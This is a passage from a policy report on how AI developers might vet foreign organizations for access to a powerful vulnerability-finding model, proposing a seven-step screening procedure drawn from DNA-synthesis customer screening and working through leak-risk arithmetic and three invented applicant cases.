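Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other", because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little without Mythos. He added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway because Glasswing was exclusive.

The two claims are compatible because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender needs to find as many as possible. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, of which an ordinary model finds 60 and a better one finds 85. The ordinary model is enough for the attacker, but a defender who uses it leaves 40 flaws in place instead of 15. A modest improvement can therefore be worth much more to the defender than to the attacker.

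The letter still weakens the strongest claims about the harm of excluding foreign defenders. A Polish electricity company that can't get Mythos 5.2 can start with a general model and find many of the same flaws. If it has never done that, it isn't yet limited by its lack of access to Mythos 5.2.

### Outside the first fifteen countries

Glasswing's June expansion went mostly to rich countries. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries, but none in Africa or Latin America.

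Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that excluded countries must deal with the effects of decisions made by groups they never joined. It discusses early warning and access to evaluation as well as access to the model. Early warning would be the easiest of these to provide, because a developer can tell a government what a new model can do without giving that government an account.

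Nobody seems to have measured how much exclusion has harmed poorer countries. The harm could be greater than in Europe, because they have fewer specialists to catch attacks that a better-prepared defender would have stopped, or smaller, because they have fewer people who could use Mythos well. As of 2024, only 15 of 48 countries in two World Bank regions of Africa had a working incident-response team, according to figures in eTrade for all's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Developing Countries*.

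Price matters too. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a full examination of a national tax system would cost $37,500 if it took a billion tokens of input and 100 million of output. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a smaller model might do a less thorough examination for about $1,500. A government with a small budget could reasonably scan ten systems with the cheaper model before scanning one with Mythos.

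### Help for those who can't use it alone

Differential access means giving defenders better or earlier access than attackers. Researchers who study it usually rate defenders on how much depends on them and how well they could use and protect the model. Apple scores high on both. The operator of a small country's power grid scores high on the first but often low on the second, because its equipment is old and it employs few specialists. A freelance bug hunter may be highly skilled even though nobody depends on her directly.

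This is more useful than ranking foreign applicants by a single measure of importance, because it suggests different help for each. Apple needs only an account. The grid operator may benefit more if access goes to the firm that already maintains its controls, along with money and engineers for the repairs. The bug hunter can do useful work in a closed test environment, but there are too many people like her to supervise closely. A developer would therefore probably remove that group first if a new model were much more dangerous.

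Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, stress that access is only a first step. Their recommendations concern American agencies, but their reasons apply at least as strongly abroad. Faster discovery can leave an operator that can't patch worse off, because attackers learn where to look from every published fix. Such an operator also needs advice on how to protect itself until it can patch, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet.

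They also warn that each partner has to protect its own access, which makes a weak operator a tempting target for thieves. This is a strong reason to look for someone who can use the model for the operator.

### One scanner for many organizations

A national response team could scan the software of several hundred hospitals, utilities and ministries through a single account, so the developer would have only one organization to vet. The team knows the language and the local suppliers, and it can often get a minister's attention when a contractor ignores a serious flaw.

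Giving one account to a team that serves many operators, instead of one to each operator, makes the operators safer only if the team is more careful than they are. Suppose a team serves 300 operators. If each had its own account and the higher MAPP leak rate of 0.22% a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 48%. With one account, held by an equally careful team, it would be 0.22%. But a leak from the team could expose all 300 operators at once, so the average number exposed each year would be the same, about 0.66. Everyone else would be safer even if the team were only as careful as the operators, because there would be one account instead of 300 that somebody could use to attack other people's software.

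The team can reduce its clients' risk by deleting each finding once the owner has repaired the flaw. A fixed scan would suit most of this work, since the team rarely needs to write exploits.

Intelligence agencies may be able to read a government team's findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and China's national team passes flaws to a group that includes an intelligence office. A team that receives a list of weaknesses in its own country's hospitals has a strong reason to get them fixed, but it may be less willing to get a flaw fixed in a foreign product that the hospitals use. The AI developer should require the team to report that kind of flaw to the product's maker by a fixed date, and should send the report itself if the team doesn't.

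Sector bodies are one alternative. *Developing Country Central Banks of the Future as Cyber-Security Champions* (2020) observes that in most developing countries no agency is responsible for protecting the financial sector from cyber threats, and proposes that the central bank do it. A central bank already knows every bank in the country and has some power to make them act. But banks might hesitate to show their worst flaws to the institution that supervises them. Sending the details to each bank first, and only the number of overdue repairs to the central bank, would remove much of that reluctance.

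ENISA could become an intermediary for the EU's 27 countries, but it is a small agency, and The Next Web expects banks to press for direct access rather than rely on it. The Commission's July plan for AI and cybersecurity may help. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If the blueprint works, European bodies could use American models on terms agreed once, instead of arguing each time about who may look into whose systems.

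For the 33 African countries that had no working response team in 2024, a developer would have to work through another organization, such as a regional team or an approved security firm paid by a donor. Either could find the flaws in a national payment system, but someone in the country would still have to fix them. If the developer offers a scan without first checking that someone there can do so, it may only add to a list of unfixed flaws.

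## How should a developer decide on a single application?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it would weigh, for example, a foreign power company's speed at fixing software flaws against concerns about one of its shareholders. We propose the seven-step procedure below for weighing such factors. Parts of it come from the synthetic DNA industry, where sellers have had US government guidance on screening since 2010.

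### How DNA sellers vet strangers

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA, and a few sequences could help a customer build a dangerous virus. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance and finds broad agreement that sellers should check every customer's identity and look much harder at anyone who orders a sequence of concern.

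They also describe screening forms from IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva. An early draft required many customers to get a sign-off from their institution's safety office. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no such approval process. If an institution is unfamiliar or can't provide a sign-off, the seller now looks for at least two of four signs:

- it is an established legal entity,
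- it provides safety oversight or training,
- its work is in the life sciences, and
- it has official approval for work with such materials.

Carter and colleagues recommend that sellers verify the same things in every country but accept different evidence for them. For example, requiring a university email address would exclude researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa who work at well-established universities but use personal addresses.

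Sellers still reach different decisions. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on what makes a customer legitimate. The US standards institute, NIST, placed twelve orders for DNA that included smallpox sequences. Sellers processed three without follow-up and asked questions about the other nine, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Some sellers may have recognized NIST as a legitimate customer, and others may not have screened the order at all.

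The closest equivalent for AI is *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which sets out criteria for choosing cyber defenders. Every candidate should have reasonable security, no major regulatory violations, a way to oversee its use of the model, and experience resolving incidents. The developer then considers other factors, including ownership, suppliers and location. But the framework has no weights or pass mark, so two reviewers could apply it to the same company and disagree.

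To settle such disagreements, the procedure proposed here lets each step stop the application, limit the access tier or add a condition, and a good result at one step does not cancel a bad result at another. A points system would settle them wrongly, because a company could earn enough points for its skilled engineers to make up for a law that forces it to give unfixed flaws to an intelligence service. The checks that take the least effort come first, as in License Exception ACE.

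### Step 1: legal bars

The developer searches sanctions and export-control lists for the applicant, its owners and everyone who would have an account. It should ask for registration numbers and for names in their original script, because Carter and colleagues report that different people with similar names often cause false matches. The developer pauses the application if it finds a possible match, and rejects it if the match is confirmed, unless the government grants a licence.

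A developer can still approve an application that requires an export licence. The US health department's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) gives the example of a foreign drug company that orders DNA from a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli*. The seller checks the government's list, gets a signed statement from the buyer, obtains an export licence and fills the order.

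The developer should record the date of the result, because a company that passed in December 2026 could need a licence a month later if the suspended affiliates rule returns in January 2027.

### Step 2: what the applicant defends and whether it can fix it

The applicant lists its products or systems, estimates how many people rely on them, names whoever can change the code, and gives the dates of its last ten security fixes. "Security research" is too vague to be an adequate purpose. Customers buying DNA often write "research purposes" on their forms, which likewise gives the seller no useful information.

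A small test would be better evidence than any of these documents. The developer could use a public model to find three modest flaws in the applicant's software, report them and time the response. The applicant passes if it releases fixes within two weeks. If it takes longer, the developer sends later findings in small batches. If it can't change the code at all, the developer should look for the organization that can.

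The test would also expose many impostors. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI set-ups on an invented company whose web address differed from a real Belgian firm's only in its ending. Eight accepted it, mostly because they found accurate information about the real firm. An impostor with a convincing website would have much more trouble releasing a new version of the real firm's product.

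### Step 3: owners and governments

The reviewer examines the share register, any agreement that lets someone appoint directors, and a list of the countries where anyone who would see the findings works. For each country, the applicant signs a statement about its duties to report flaws. The reviewer then writes down who could pressure whom, and what the person under pressure could hand over.

If a country requires organizations to report unfixed flaws to the state, the developer should not allow direct use of the model from that country. If an owner can replace the applicant's managers, that owner must agree in writing not to access the findings. If the applicant won't reveal who controls it, the developer should share only reports on the applicant's own products, shortly before a fix comes out.

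### Step 4: security and record

An outside audit is good evidence. Anthropic already accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, two common kinds of security audit, from companies with their own attack-testing teams. For Red Team Access, it also asks applicants to attest that their staff use devices the organization controls. A reviewer could check this in a ten-minute video call by watching an employee try to sign in from an unapproved laptop.

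If an applicant lacks a control, the developer limits its access tier until it adds the control. The developer shouldn't penalize an applicant for a past breach that it disclosed and whose cause it repaired, but should reject one that concealed a breach. A young company may never have had an incident to resolve, so the developer could run a practice incident instead of applying the criterion in *Asymmetry by Design* literally.

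For applicants without an audit, the developer could adapt the IBBIS rule and require two of these three: a year of published security fixes, full membership of FIRST, and a reference from an organization that has trusted the applicant with details of unfixed flaws. The two should come from different sources, because someone who can forge one company document can usually forge another.

### Step 5: the lowest tier that serves the purpose

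The applicant lists its tasks and explains, for each one, why the next tier down would not be enough. Anthropic asks for this explanation only from applicants for Specialized Access, its top tier. In early October, Anthropic told applicants that it would place them at the highest tier their information supported. Under that rule, an applicant with good paperwork could get access it didn't need. Applicants now choose a tier themselves.

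If a fixed scan can do the work, the developer approves only that. DNA sellers make a similar compromise. In another of HHS's examples, an amateur biologist's order includes pieces that she could assemble into part of a plant virus. If she can't explain them, the seller offers to supply the rest of the order.

### Step 6: notice to the government

The developer gives officials ten working days' notice before it opens the account. A written legal order stops the approval, and an objection without reasons suspends it until a set date.

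### Step 7: reasons, appeal and a review date

HHS recommends that DNA sellers keep their reasons for filling or refusing a flagged order for at least three years. An AI developer should keep its reasons for each decision for at least as long. It should also write to the applicant, stating which step decided the result and what evidence would change it. The developer can leave details that would help a fraudster out of the letter, but whoever hears an appeal must see them.

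Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, also within ten working days. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules describe such an appeal. A refused applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days but can't correct an application it has already sent. After a technical fault at OpenAI removed individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, the company told them that reapplying did not guarantee they would get it back. If a developer removes a partner's access by mistake, it should restore that access while it fixes the problem, unless there is evidence of danger.

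A letter of approval also gives the review date.

### Why one more partner matters

In the earlier illustration, each partner has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, so a new partner is as likely to leak if it is the 51st as if it is the 201st. The chance of at least one leak is 39.5% with 50 partners and 86.6% with 200. The 51st partner raises that chance by 0.6 percentage points and the 201st by only 0.13, but the smaller increase doesn't mean that a developer with 200 partners can add another at almost no risk.

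Each partner adds 0.01 to the expected number of leaks a year, whether it is the first or the 201st, so the expected total is 0.5 with 50 partners and 2 with 200. Counting only whether any leak happens in a year is a mistake, because it ignores the harm from further leaks. A leak of flaws in Danish hospitals' software is no less harmful because someone has already leaked flaws in Korean banks' software. A developer that approves 150 more partners because each one seems to hardly matter accepts, on average, an extra 1.5 leaks a year.

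In practice, partners' risks of leaking are not independent, because many use the same suppliers and one government can pressure several companies at once. Suppose the 200 partners fall into ten groups of 20, and everyone in a group leaks together or not at all. The chance of at least one leak in a year drops to 9.6%, but the expected number of leaks is still 2 because they come 20 at a time. A developer should therefore avoid having too many partners that rely on the same contractor.

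The 1% is also a guess, and several times higher than the rates that MAPP's record suggested.

### Most rejections may be mistakes

Suppose 1,000 organizations apply and 20 of them are unsafe. The developer's check rejects 80% of the unsafe applicants and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Rejected | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

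The check reduces the unsafe share of partners from 2% to about 0.4%, but 49 of the 65 applicants it rejects are safe. This is the best argument for allowing appeals. If a second reviewer reinstates 80% of the safe applicants and wrongly reinstates 10% of the unsafe ones, the programme gains 39 defenders and about two more unsafe partners. That is probably worthwhile for a fixed scan but not for broad use, so appeals for broad use should require new evidence.

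Second reviews cost money. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many people who commented on the American DNA guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening.

Letting rejected applicants reapply is riskier than letting them appeal. If an unsafe applicant had an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it would have a 59% chance of getting in within four attempts. Reviewers should therefore see every earlier application from the same people.

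The rates are doubtful too. The closest measurements come from Acelas and colleagues, who gave reviewers 41 profiles based on real researchers. Two human experts correctly decided whether to raise a concern 89.0% of the time, and the best AI model did so 90.2% of the time. The AI-assisted check cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's review, compared with $14.04 for a person working alone. But the reviewers were checking facts such as an employer or an email address, not predicting what a customer would do, and none of the profiles was designed to deceive them.

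An average catch rate also may not show which unsafe applicants get through. If 15 of the 20 unsafe applicants are clumsy impostors and five work for a capable intelligence service, a check could reach an 80% catch rate by stopping all 15 impostors and only one of the five. The four it admits would then be the most dangerous kind of applicant.

Wrongful rejections may also fall unevenly. Acelas and colleagues warn that customers with little online presence face longer reviews or more suspicion, which could particularly affect researchers in poorer countries. The developer should calculate its rejection rate and the success rate of appeals by region. If applicants from Kenya win half their appeals and those from Britain win a tenth, the reviewers are probably misjudging Kenyan documents.

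To measure some of its errors, the developer could pay outsiders to submit invented applications, including ones from a look-alike company and an honest firm with few documents. It should decide beforehand how many wrong approvals and wrong rejections it will tolerate. NIST supplies a similar test each month for the software that DNA sellers use to spot dangerous sequences. Each set contains 200 sequences that the software should flag, 200 that it shouldn't, and 600 ungraded ones. To pass, a seller must flag more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and get more than 75% of its answers right. In July 2026, the median scores on these two measures were about 97% and 98%, according to NIST.

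### Benefit and harm at each tier

The company that makes the hospital viewers can serve as an example. One point of benefit is one serious flaw that the company fixes sooner because of the developer's model, and harm is measured in the same units. The example assumes a 1% chance of misuse or a leak in a year. The table compares the beginning of the head start with a later time when anyone can download a model that finds four-fifths of the flaws that the developer's model finds. All the numbers are invented.

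| Tier | Benefit at first | Expected harm at first | Benefit later | Expected harm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | 40 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Fixed scan | 60 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Supervised use | 70 | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| Broad use | 75 | 102 | 15 | 22 |

The benefit falls to a fifth because the company could now find most of the flaws without the developer. The harm from turning the model against other people's software also falls to a fifth. The harm from a leaked report stays the same, at 1 point for the findings tier and 2 points for each of the other tiers.

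A fixed scan is the best choice in both periods, but its lead over supervised use shrinks from 10 points to 2, so it becomes less worthwhile to argue at length about which to grant. *Asymmetry by Design* similarly suggests that developers may prefer to promote wide access once open models match their own. A stronger model raises the benefits and harms again, so the developer has to repeat the comparison at each release.

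The result depends heavily on the 1% chance of misuse. Early on, supervised use is better than a fixed scan if the chance is below 0.5%, and MAPP's rates were lower than that. Broad use is the best option only if the chance is below about 0.06%. So two careful developers who agree on every fact about the viewer company could choose different tiers if they estimate the chance of misuse differently.

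A firm that tests other companies' defences would have different numbers, because it can do little of its work at the lower tiers. If broad use brought it 200 points of benefit, access would be worth the risk as long as the chance of misuse was below about 2%.

The same figures suggest that it makes sense to decide quickly on scans, but that a longer review can make sense for broad use. If the benefit builds up evenly over a five-month head start, a one-month review of the viewer company at the fixed-scan tier gives up 12 points of benefit to avoid at most 2 points of harm. A one-month review of the testing firm gives up 40 points of benefit, but would avoid about 51 points of harm if it halved the risk.

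### Three applications

The following three applicants are invented. The table gives the facts and the result at each step.

| Step | Power operator in an allied country | National response team in a non-aligned country | Security firm that also sells attack tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Law | No match on any list | No match on any list | No match, and it has its own export licences |
| 2. Defends and fixes | A grid serving six million people; fixed three test flaws in nine days | 120 hospitals, utilities and ministries; their suppliers fixed two of three test flaws | Its clients' systems; clients fix about 70% of what it reports |
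| 3. Owners and state | A rival state's company holds 22% and appoints one of nine directors | The security service can demand any ministry's files | Its founders own it; 30% of its income comes from police and intelligence agencies |
| 4. Security | Good audit, but one password opens both office and control systems | No audit; FIRST membership and a good reference | Excellent audit, but testers and exploit writers share a network |
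| 5. Lowest useful tier | Fixed scan, plus supervised use for three engineers | Fixed scan | Broad use |
| 6. Notice | Sent, no objection | Sent, no objection | Not needed after a refusal |
| 7. Decision | Scan now, supervised use later; review in six months | Scan of ten systems; review in three months | Refusal, with an invitation to reapply |

### The power operator

The investor's 22% stake matters less than the two engineers on the staff list whom it lends to the operator. They work in the team that programs the substations and would see every flaw found there. The operator has to keep both of them away from the accounts and the reports. Its board also passes a resolution that excludes the investor's director from the findings.

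The fixed scan can begin once these two conditions are met. The three engineers can use the model under supervision once the operator has separated its office accounts from its control systems, because an intruder who stole one password could otherwise reach the model, the list of flaws and the grid. If the investor rejects the resolution, the operator gets only the findings, sent in small batches to its head of security. A second board seat for the investor would trigger an immediate review.

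A more cautious developer might share only findings from the start. The White House had SK Telecom removed over ties that look weaker than these, and a new dispute could put other foreign partners' access at risk. A less cautious developer might grant supervised use immediately, reasoning that criminals can already use GLM-5.3 to study the operator's software. That argument would be strongest if the grid were already under attack.

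### The national response team

The developer should assume that the security service will read everything the team receives. The service might keep flaws in foreign products for its own use, so the team gets scan results only for code written for the ten systems. The developer reports any flaw in a foreign product directly to its maker and tells the team when a fix is available. The drawback is that until then, the hospitals are exposed to those flaws without knowing it.

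Each system's owner also has to consent in writing, because otherwise the government could use the team to look for weaknesses in the software of a newspaper or an opposition party. After three months, the developer adds more systems if the owners have fixed at least seven in ten of the serious flaws. If they have fixed hardly any, the developer pauses the scans and helps fix the flaws.

Some developers would refuse this application. Anthropic's list of reasons in October included the risk that someone could compel access, which is close to certain here. Others would work through a regional organization outside the security service's reach. That is safer if such an organization exists and can persuade local suppliers to act, but a distant office may have trouble persuading them. A developer that wanted the team to handle live attacks might also add supervised use, since a fixed scan is of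 little help to someone who needs to understand unfamiliar malicious software quickly.

### The firm that sells attack tools

This firm is the most skilled of the three applicants, and its audit is the best. But a flaw it found with the model could be worth more to its exploit business than to the client who paid for the test. The firm promises to report every such flaw to the software's maintainer. Nobody could tell whether it was keeping that promise, because it won't name its government customers or let an outsider compare the exploits it sells with the model's logs.

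Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of misuse at 5%. On the earlier figures, broad use would bring 200 points of benefit and about 510 of expected harm, so the developer refuses it. In its letter, the developer offers a fixed scan of the firm's own products instead and explains what would change the decision. The firm would have to move its testers into a separate company, with their own network and managers, and let an independent auditor check what happens to the flaws they find. Even then, the testing company would need approval for client work, and Anthropic treats each service as a separate application.

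Reasonable developers would disagree most about this case. Microsoft's MAPP rules would exclude the firm, while Anthropic might admit it because police and intelligence agencies provide only 30% of its income. A developer could also argue that the firm already finds zero-days without help, so the model would help it less than it would help a beginner. A reviewer who put the chance of misuse at 1% and kept the other figures the same would approve the application.

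Some developers would not object to allied police forces using these exploits under a warrant. They could admit the firm for that reason, but they should then record law enforcement as the approved purpose and tell their other partners that the programme is no longer only for defence.
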